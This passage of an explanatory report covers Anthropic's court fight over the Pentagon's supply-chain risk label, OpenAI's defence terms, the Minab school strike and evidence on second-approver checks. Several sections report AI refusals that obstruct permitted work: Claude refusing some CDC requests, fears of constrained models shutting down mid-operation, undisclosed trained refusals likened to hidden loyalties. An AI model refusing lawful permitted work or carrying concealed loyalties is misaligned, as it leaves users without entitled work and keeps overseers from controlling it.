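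The formal designation, dated 3 March, also shows what can happen when one official holds several roles. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while negotiating a contract with Anthropic, the company he was assessing. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply-chain assessments of AI. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters to the committees.

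### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Late March: injunction against the government | 8 April: designation stays in force during the case |
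| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in late November | Further appeals likely | Request for a rehearing undecided |

The March injunction stopped the government from following through while the San Francisco case proceeded, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. People who doubt that a state can check itself during a war would expect this kind of deference. The ruling kept Claude out of contractors' defence work, MeriTalk reported, though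 the injunction left Anthropic free to work with other agencies.

Lin gave her final judgment in August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given the company a chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

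The appeals court reached a different result in September because the 2018 law is broader. The majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception because it appears in the same law as sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

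On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected it to take this case too. While the September ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a limit may lose all its defence business, including work as a subcontractor.

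### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This democratic argument for a single chain of command is strong against a company, because voters can't remove a chief executive. If several suppliers each set their own conditions, commanders would also have to remember which software they could use for which lawful task.

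The Pentagon's practical worry is that it will depend on its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan with confidence if a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A mild precedent occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. Nobody had acted in bad faith. A similar refusal would matter much more when a missile launcher is about to disappear into a tunnel.

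Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If he understood them correctly, the arrangement would be useless for a strike decided in minutes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic replies that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a job the product cannot safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess its military expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Stating a product's limits and offering to leave do not amount to a veto over the war, though the company's departure may be expensive for the Pentagon.

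The reliability argument supports a limit on autonomous weapons much better than one on surveillance. Whether Claude can tell a missile launcher from a fuel lorry is a technical question, and an independent tester could help settle it by comparing Claude's error rate with that of trained operators. The weapons limit should lapse when the model passes. The surveillance limit rests more on a judgement about what the law ought to permit, which in a democracy is mainly for legislators to make. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company is entitled to turn down a sale on moral grounds, but a commander can't use its moral objection to judge whether a weapon works.

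Neither limit did much to restrict the kind of AI that Maven provides. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but warfare is not autonomous when an officer approves the targets that software has ranked. The contract would have allowed most of what critics object to about targeting in Iran.

### OpenAI's terms

The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which published parts of their agreement. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It also provides, citing Directive 3000.09, that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved.

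OpenAI's clause on weapons probably restricts the Pentagon less than Anthropic's did, because it largely repeats the department's own rules, which permit autonomous weapons that pass senior review. OpenAI said the agreement fixes those rules as they stood at signing, which would be useful protection if the Pentagon loosens them. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater", though his company, Anthropic, had just lost the business to OpenAI.

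OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the Pentagon on who decides about operations. According to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, he told employees that they might approve of the Iran strike and disapprove of the Venezuelan operation, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

One company's refusal is a weak check if another will take the contract, as Palantir did when Google left Project Maven. A refusal by every leading supplier at once would be much harder to work around. No such joint refusal has happened, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Skilled staff are hard to replace, so their objections may restrain a supplier more than a competitor's refusal on principle does.

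### What a supplier can see or stop

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic could not do this, according to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Two Anthropic executives explained the technical arrangements in sworn declarations, which the government did not dispute.

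Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic can't read what users type, alter the model or switch it off. The model does not change by itself. An update replaces it with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test first. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy is only a promise in a contract, and Anthropic has no direct way to find out whether the Pentagon keeps it.

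Suppose an analyst asks Claude to rank targets, and one is a clinic that the database still lists as a barracks. Anthropic would not see the request, the ranking or the strike. It would probably learn of the mistake from the news.

The supplier influences the model mainly through training, before the military deploys it. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a classified network with no connection to its maker. The majority in the Washington case relied on this point, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This reasoning is fair, because a military that wants the newest model has to accept the training that comes with it.

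When a supplier discloses the refusals it has trained into a model, testers can find out when the model refuses, and commanders can plan around it. Undisclosed refusals present the Pentagon with a version of the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other models of that kind. The worry is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models independently, including those of suppliers that accept all the Pentagon's terms.

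### When the vendor keeps the logs

A company that runs its model on its own servers could record each request and answer, so it might notice misuse that Anthropic would miss. It would also hold the evidence after a bad strike, but it would have reason to keep the logs private. They might show that the model misread an image, which could lead to lost sales or lawsuits, or that an officer approved the target in five seconds, which would embarrass the company's customer. Human Rights Watch also notes that suppliers echo the military's sense of urgency about AI, and that trade secrets can prevent users from finding out how a system produced its answer.

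Giving the Pentagon sole custody of the logs would only move the conflict of interest. It would be better for a third body, such as the inspector general, to hold a copy. If secrecy prevents that, the system could send the third body a cryptographic hash of each log as it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It doesn't reveal the log's contents, so the third body could store it without knowing the target. Investigators who later obtained the log could recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one to see whether anyone had edited the log. This method can't detect events that the software never recorded.

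### Talks at the United Nations

In June 2026, states, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI, which the General Assembly had called for in resolution 80/58. The exchanges could not make binding rules. In a briefing prepared for them, Human Rights Watch urged states to clarify how existing law applies to AI in targeting and to develop common practice on testing, legal reviews and reviews after attacks. It criticized earlier declarations for relying on vague talk of "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties.

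An agreed standard for testing would be useful even if it were voluntary. For example, an Australian officer who works with an ally's targeting software could ask whether the ally had tested it to that standard, although the ally could decline to answer.

Separate talks on autonomous weapons are taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so any member, including the United States and Russia, can block a result. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. A new protocol to the convention would take effect six months after 20 states agreed to be bound by it, and would bind only the states that joined.

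Enforcement would also be difficult. An inspector can count missiles or test a sample for nerve agent, but the same drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, depending on its software. The wreckage may not show whether anyone approved the attack. An inspector would need the drone's logs, which states guard closely.

### A moratorium on AI in targeting decisions

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adequate safeguards. The Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of more than 300 groups that it helped found, is calling for the same moratorium. This would cover software that recommends targets, including generative AI. Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty for autonomous weapons.

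States could lift the moratorium once they met several conditions. Systems could not depend on unreliable data or on data gathered in breach of human rights. People would have to control the systems at a speed and scale the human mind can handle, and make decisions deliberately and with adequate information. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states would have to be open about how they use them.

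The main argument for stopping now instead of testing more is that testing may not enable commanders to anticipate the effects of an attack, as the law requires. Engineers can rarely prove mathematically how a machine-learning system will behave, so they depend on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture. Results from one war may not apply in another. A model that performs well over Ukrainian fields could fail in an Iranian city. Human Rights Watch argues that withdrawing a bad system later is not enough, because by then the military will have tested it on real people.

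The proposal has serious problems. It is unclear whether AI is the "basis" for a decision if software flags a building and an analyst then confirms from fresh imagery that soldiers are using it. Requiring explainability could also turn a temporary halt into a nearly permanent ban, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large neural network reaches an answer. The risk to civilians should be compared with the risk when people do the same work, because people also misidentify buildings. A moratorium would remove tools used to look for civilians near a target as well as those that find targets faster.

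States that observed the moratorium would also have no way to check whether their enemies did. The demand for immediate transparency is more practical, because one government could meet it alone without giving up any capability. For example, it could publish how many civilian deaths it attributes to strikes in which AI helped select the target.

### Who could examine a strike

Neither set of UN talks can investigate a particular attack, and the moratorium has no inspectors. They could establish norms, which other states might use to pressure an ally. A government that hosts American bases could ask for an explanation of a strike launched from its territory and restrict access if it got none. But it would be acting for its own reasons and might keep quiet to protect the alliance.

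Human rights groups can examine strikes without anyone's permission, using survivors' accounts, photographs and satellite images. Casualty recorders have documented civilian deaths that militaries left out of their own counts. Human Rights Watch has also examined the software, and found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But these groups can't compel an officer to testify or a military to release a system's records. They can often show that a bomb hit a clinic, but usually not whether the error came from the database, the model or the person who approved the target.

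A supplier could help with that last question by running the recorded inputs through the same version of its model. But the military would have to hand over the inputs, and the supplier would be investigating its own product.

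## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American munitions apparently hit at least five buildings in and around a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, a city about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. One of them was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. American planners seem to have listed the school as part of the base, the sort of mistake a second check should catch.

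Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and that teachers in Minab called parents to pick up their children. One father collected his ten-year-old and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving off.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months searching open sources and identified 157 victims by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media also use 168, but news outlets differ on what that number covers. The Associated Press gives it as the total, while *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) gives it as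 the number of children, plus 14 adults. Airwars' list fits the AP's version much better. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch. Democratic senators used the same figure, including about 120 children, in a July letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). They wrote that, if the figure is right, no US military incident since 1991 has killed more civilians.

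The Pentagon has confirmed little beyond the fact that it is investigating. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, in March, unnamed officials said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Physical evidence also suggests this. Just Security cites a video, geolocated by the investigative group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval facility next to the school on the day of the school strike. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks.

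President Trump has disputed this, first blaming Iran and then saying in late June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that pictures of missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Most of what follows about the causes comes from unnamed officials, or from members of Congress repeating press reports.

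### A correction outside the target database

The school building had once belonged to the base. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to satellite imagery that The Washington Post (2026) examined with outside experts. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Neither the officers' children nor the base next door made the school a lawful target.

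Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, which still listed the building as part of the naval base.

At least one analyst recorded in 2019 that the site appeared to have become a school, according to the press reports that the senators cite. But the note went into a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official database staff use to develop targets. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the military staffs and agencies involved, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

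This was partly a failure in fielding, because the military had put two systems into service without a link between them, so a correction in one could reach the other only if somebody transferred it. It is not publicly known who, if anyone, was responsible for doing so. Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth in a letter what formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target and what happens to the target afterwards (Kaine (2026)).

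Analysts reportedly reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without anyone updating the database. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". It is unclear what those reviewers saw. If they looked at the imagery and missed the fence and the new entrance, they needed better tools or more time. If they recognised the school but recorded it somewhere that target developers never looked, the military repeatedly failed to pass on correct information it already had.

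Checking the entry against public sources would have taken little effort. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that an internet search could have revealed the school and that Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

A separate safeguard, the no-strike list, was also out of date. Wes Bryant, who formerly led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the center was updating the list until Hegseth cut its staff. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That explanation is incomplete because the database had already been wrong for about nine years when Hegseth took office, though the cuts may have removed people who could have caught the mistake in time.

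### Approving targets on old intelligence

The compound was probably a deliberate target. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled by the United States over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab. Without that comparison, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

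CNN reported in July, citing three unnamed sources, that the platform staff use to develop targets had displayed alerts that the intelligence was years old and the targets "needed to be re-vetted", but senior commanders approved them anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", because the commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Common Dreams summarise the story. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about it.

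An alert of this kind showed only that an entry was old, whereas the 2019 note would have shown that the building was a school. Much of the Iranian target list was apparently similarly outdated, with intelligence on many sites more than a decade old. When hundreds of entries carry the same alert, it does not help a commander identify the one that is wrong, and people soon learn to click past it. That makes the decision easier to understand but hardly excuses it, since the alerts also meant that much of the list needed checking.

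Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable". A naval base would have been in the same place a week later. That weakens the argument a commander might make against holding targets back on the opening day of a war, which is that the enemy will soon move whatever it can. The senators also pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so at least some of the haste was its own choice.

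If CNN's sources are right, the approval is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether a particular commander broke the law depends on what that person knew about the building, and only the unpublished investigation is likely to show that.

### An outside investigator and a missing assessment

In the Pentagon's review, analysts finished the first two phases of battle damage assessment within a week and found that US forces had hit the school. The review then slowed.

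| Date in 2026 | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 March | Analysts complete the first two phases of damage assessment | Unnamed sources |
| March | Central Command opens an investigation under an officer from outside its chain of command | Official |
| April | The officer submits a report to Central Command | Members of Congress and an unnamed US official |
| 19 May | Admiral Cooper says the investigation is "coming to an end" | On the record |
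| Early July | The third phase of damage assessment has still not begun | Unnamed sources |
| 8 October | House Democrats write that the Pentagon has neither accepted responsibility nor released the findings | Public letter |
| 26 November | The findings remain unpublished | Press report |

Cooper's remark comes from Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The October letter comes from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), and the November report comes from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

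The main dispute is over the third phase, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the military almost always does this immediately after a noteworthy strike, and that skipping it was unprecedented. One of them said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation and blocked others from looking into the strike.

A US official told CNN that the Pentagon meant the investigation to replace the third phase, and that the two could not take place together. The official said the first two phases had shown that the case needed a thorough inquiry by a body outside Central Command with no ties to any agency involved in the strike. One of CNN's sources disagreed and said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

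The official has a point about independence. The DIA supplied the outdated data, so in a third-phase review its analysts would have been examining their own agency's mistake. That is a reason to keep the agency from deciding who was at fault, but the third phase was never meant to decide that. The review's analysis could have served as evidence for the investigator, who would have been free to discount it. It might also have turned up other outdated entries while the bombing continued.

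CNN's sources suggested a less creditable motive. One said that leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want Minab to lead to a repeat of the dispute that followed the US bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Trump had said those strikes "obliterated" the facilities, but the DIA carried out a third-phase assessment without waiting for Central Command to ask, and concluded that the strikes had not done so. After the press reported the DIA's conclusion, the White House and Hegseth were furious with the agency's leaders, and its director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

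The dismissal came after the assessment, but this does not prove that the assessment caused it, and the account of the leaders' motives in 2026 comes from a single unnamed source. Still, any later director of the agency would know what happened to Kruse and might well wait for an order before starting another unwelcome review.

The investigation was much less independent at the end than at the start. Pentagon officials say it was conducted by a general from outside Central Command, whom they have not named. But Central Command commissioned the investigation and received the report. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of its officers could see what service members had said in interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information. The US official attributed the delay to the need to examine the case further, because the failures went back years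 and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish a short interim account.

Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the report. In March, 121 House members wrote to Hegseth, and the Pentagon replied that Central Command would share the results when the investigation was complete. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). About two dozen senators set a deadline of 20 July for the full text, and Kaine asked who else had to approve it and on what criteria. The pressure came mostly from Democrats, though Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information. Hegseth said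 he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right".

### What is known about AI's part

No public finding attributes the Minab strike to an error by an AI system, but the Pentagon has released no findings, so such an error remains possible.

Press accounts have changed over time. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images and search public records on a scale that people cannot. In November, O'Connor noted that several media reports citing US officials listed "over-reliance on AI" among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

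The two accounts could both be right. If the official database listed the school as a naval building, a program that ranked the database's targets by military value would score it as one, and the software would be working correctly. An officer who took the ranking as a sign that somebody had recently checked the site would be relying too much on the software, even though the original mistake was human.

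No public account establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed the Minab compound, ranked it or played any part in its approval. The Decoder, summarising earlier reports, says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets and less for fixed sites it has already listed.

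If the tool that held the 2019 note fed Maven's map, someone should explain why the note did not appear beside the target. If it did not, Maven had the same gap as the older systems around it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. An obvious example would be a tool that searches public records for schools near each target.

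### What a division of roles would have changed

More reviewers would probably not have corrected the database, since several reviews after 2019 left the entry unchanged. A reviewer required to use recent imagery would have had a much better chance of catching the error, because the fence, the separate entrance and the play area were visible from above.

Dividing authority over the alerts might have saved the school. The commanders who wanted a long list of targets for the first day could also disregard the alerts about those targets. A rule could have required a separate office to clear each alert before the target went forward. If half of the 1,000 or so targets hit on the first day carried an alert, and an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each with a recent image, the checks would have taken 250 hours. That is about three days for ten analysts on eight-hour shifts, and the administration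 had weeks. It would have been harder to give the office enough standing to refuse senior commanders on the eve of a war. Without that standing, the analysts would have come under the same pressure to clear the list quickly.

The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate the strike, but it left Central Command, which was under investigation, in charge of the result. If the general had sent the report to the Pentagon's inspector general and the armed services committees on the same day as to Central Command, Cooper's staff could not have delayed it on their own. Hegseth could still have classified it, and Trump could still have said that nobody would ever know what happened.

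The analyst's note could have moved from one system to the other only if the two were linked or a named person had the job of copying corrections across. The offices that field the systems were best placed to arrange either, and no division of roles would have moved the note without one of them.

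## Does a second approver catch mistakes?

The Minab school stayed on the target list through several reviews after 2019, so adding reviewers doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In theory, a second check could stop most of the wrong strikes that the first one misses, as long as the two checkers make different mistakes and, as Sagan warned, don't relax because someone else is also checking. Militaries have published very little about how well second checks work in targeting, but nuclear forces, banks and hospitals have required them for decades, and their experience is a better guide than theory.

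### Two keys and two crews

A well-known military example of a second check is the launch procedure for the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile kept in an underground silo. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch control centre. Two officers would receive a coded order, check that it was authentic and each take a key from a locked safe. The commander would read out the code character by character while the deputy repeated it, and then they would turn their keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post.

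Today's Minuteman III works in much the same way, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. The two officers in a crew turn their keys to cast one vote, and a launch takes votes from two separate crews. This stops a crew from launching on its own. The Air Force also designed the votes partly to make sure that a missile launches when the president orders it, so other crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. A second approver in targeting would need a different rule, under which one refusal stops a strike.

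The wider two-person rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). No Minuteman crew has ever launched without authority, which is some evidence that dual control works against a rogue officer, though nobody knows how many officers would have tried.

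The launch crews do not check whether the order is a good one. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the president is the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a launch because of a false radar warning, all four officers would find the code genuine and turn their keys.

An officer who confirms that a target is on the approved list and that the paperwork is complete is doing roughly what a missile crew does. This check can stop a strike that nobody authorised, but not a strike on a clinic listed as a barracks.

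### The Minot flight of 2007

Checking the state of a weapon is closer to checking a target, because in both cases the checker has to look at something and decide what it is. In 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were removing the warheads from old cruise missiles and sending the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. On 30 August a B-52 bomber was due to carry 12 of them, six on a pylon under each wing.

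After making the movement plan, staff at Minot swapped one pylon for another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They updated the plan but not the work documents crews used each day. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and its six missiles still had nuclear warheads.

According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the crew that opened the storage building was supposed to verify every payload but did not do so properly. The crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them and the aircrew who flew them should each have verified the payload again, but none followed the procedure. The bomber flew to Barksdale, Louisiana, with six nuclear warheads under one wing. A crew there then did the check correctly and found them.

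The four checks at Minot were far from independent, because everyone seems to have started out believing the missiles were harmless. The crew at Barksdale had good reason to believe the same, but they inspected the missiles anyway.

The board found that the checks had weakened over years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes with no other work under way, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer during it to save time. Minot had once marked pylons without warheads with placards on several sides and orange cones all around, but by 2007 it used one sheet of paper. Crews had stopped signing for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, although the crews who moved warheads for land-based missiles still did so. Some people did not think that "verify" required them to look at the missile. Inspectors had not noticed any of these changes.

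People at Minot shortened the second check a little at a time, without anyone deciding to abolish it, presumably because it never found anything. A second approver in targeting would face the same temptation, since most targets would be valid and most checks would seem a waste of time. The board wanted signatures against serial numbers again. The equivalent for a target would be a record of which image the second officer examined and when it was taken, which is harder to fill in without checking than a tick box.

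But three and a half years after the flight, the same board reviewed the Air Force's nuclear units, found progress, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*).

### Barings and Société Générale

Barings, a British merchant bank, is the standard example of what happens without separate duties. Nick Leeson ran its futures trading floor in Singapore and also supervised the back-office staff who settled his trades and reconciled the accounts. He put his losses in an account that he had those staff leave out of reports to London. In 1994, internal auditors warned that he held too much power and recommended that someone else take over the back office. The bank had not made the change by February 1995, when it discovered losses of £827 million and collapsed.

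At Société Générale, a large French bank, Jérôme Kerviel traded while other departments confirmed his trades and monitored his risk. He still built up unauthorised bets of about €50 billion, which he hid by entering fictitious trades that appeared to cancel them out. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed his positions in January 2008.

The bank's own inspectors later found that its controls had raised more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading over about a year and a half. Staff would ask him about a discrepancy, he would give an explanation or cancel the trade, and they would close the query. Most of them followed their procedures, which required them to resolve each discrepancy but not to find out why the same trader kept producing more. Kerviel had previously worked in one of the control departments and knew what would satisfy his former colleagues.

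Both cases involved a man trying to deceive the people checking him, whereas most targeting errors are honest mistakes. They are also a biased sample, because traders whom a back office catches early rarely become well known. Barings is still good evidence against letting one person hold both jobs. Société Générale suggests that a separate checker needs a reason to pursue an alert and the standing to stop a senior colleague while investigating it. Commanders at Minab also reportedly went ahead despite alerts, although nobody had deceived them.

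### Double-checking drugs

Unlike the nuclear and banking cases, hospitals offer a count of errors with and without a second check. Children's hospitals commonly require two nurses to verify a drug before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

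The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Its policy said the check had to be independent, so the first nurse was not supposed to tell the second what to expect.

| What happened when policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| "Primed" check, where the first nurse shared details | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

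The nurses almost always double-checked doses when the rule required it, but almost never in the way the hospital intended. Instead, one nurse would say something like "ten milligrams of morphine" and the other would look at the syringe and agree. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

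The checks may still have helped. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so the comparison is imprecise, and double-checking could have cut the odds of an error by about a third or raised them by about a fifth. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to learn much about independent checking.

But nurses on the same wards also chose to double-check 416 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses, although hardly any of these checks were independent either. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd is probably paying attention, and so is the colleague who comes over. The nurses who chose to double-check were also less likely to be doing other tasks at the same time, which might explain some of the difference.

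*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found only 13 studies worth including, three of them of good quality, and concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety group, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that a shortage of good studies is no reason to give up the practice. The institute favours independent checks only for selected high-risk drugs.

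### What happens when the check really is independent

Researchers then ran an experiment that was not possible on the wards. They had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals give simulated doses, some with deliberate errors, both alone and in pairs whose members had to check independently. In the results, published in March 2026, single nurses caught 66.3 per cent of the errors and pairs caught 77.7 per cent.

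This gain is real but much smaller than theory predicts. If each nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors and the two check independently, a pair should miss only about 11 per cent. The pairs missed 22.3 per cent. In the formula for two checks given earlier, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, even though the procedure was designed to keep the nurses' judgements separate.

Part of the shortfall came from reduced effort rather than shared mistakes. Nurses early in their careers caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair, apparently because they knew someone else would look. Pairing did not significantly improve detection among nurses with less than five years' experience, but it raised detection among experienced nurses from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent. Military headquarters often give routine checking to junior staff, but on this evidence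 experienced staff should do it.

Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* presents the simulation team's case for ending mandatory double-checking. It cites a health service that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital among 4,417 children followed over 40 months. That is reassuring for the hospital, but a rare disaster could easily fail to appear among a few thousand patients. A wrong drug dose is also often harmless or reversible, while a wrong strike is not, so a military could reasonably accept a more burdensome check for a similar gain.

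Rules alone seem unlikely to make people check properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists reasons nurses skip the check, including frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check is unnecessary. An operations centre in the first week of a war would have most of these problems.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

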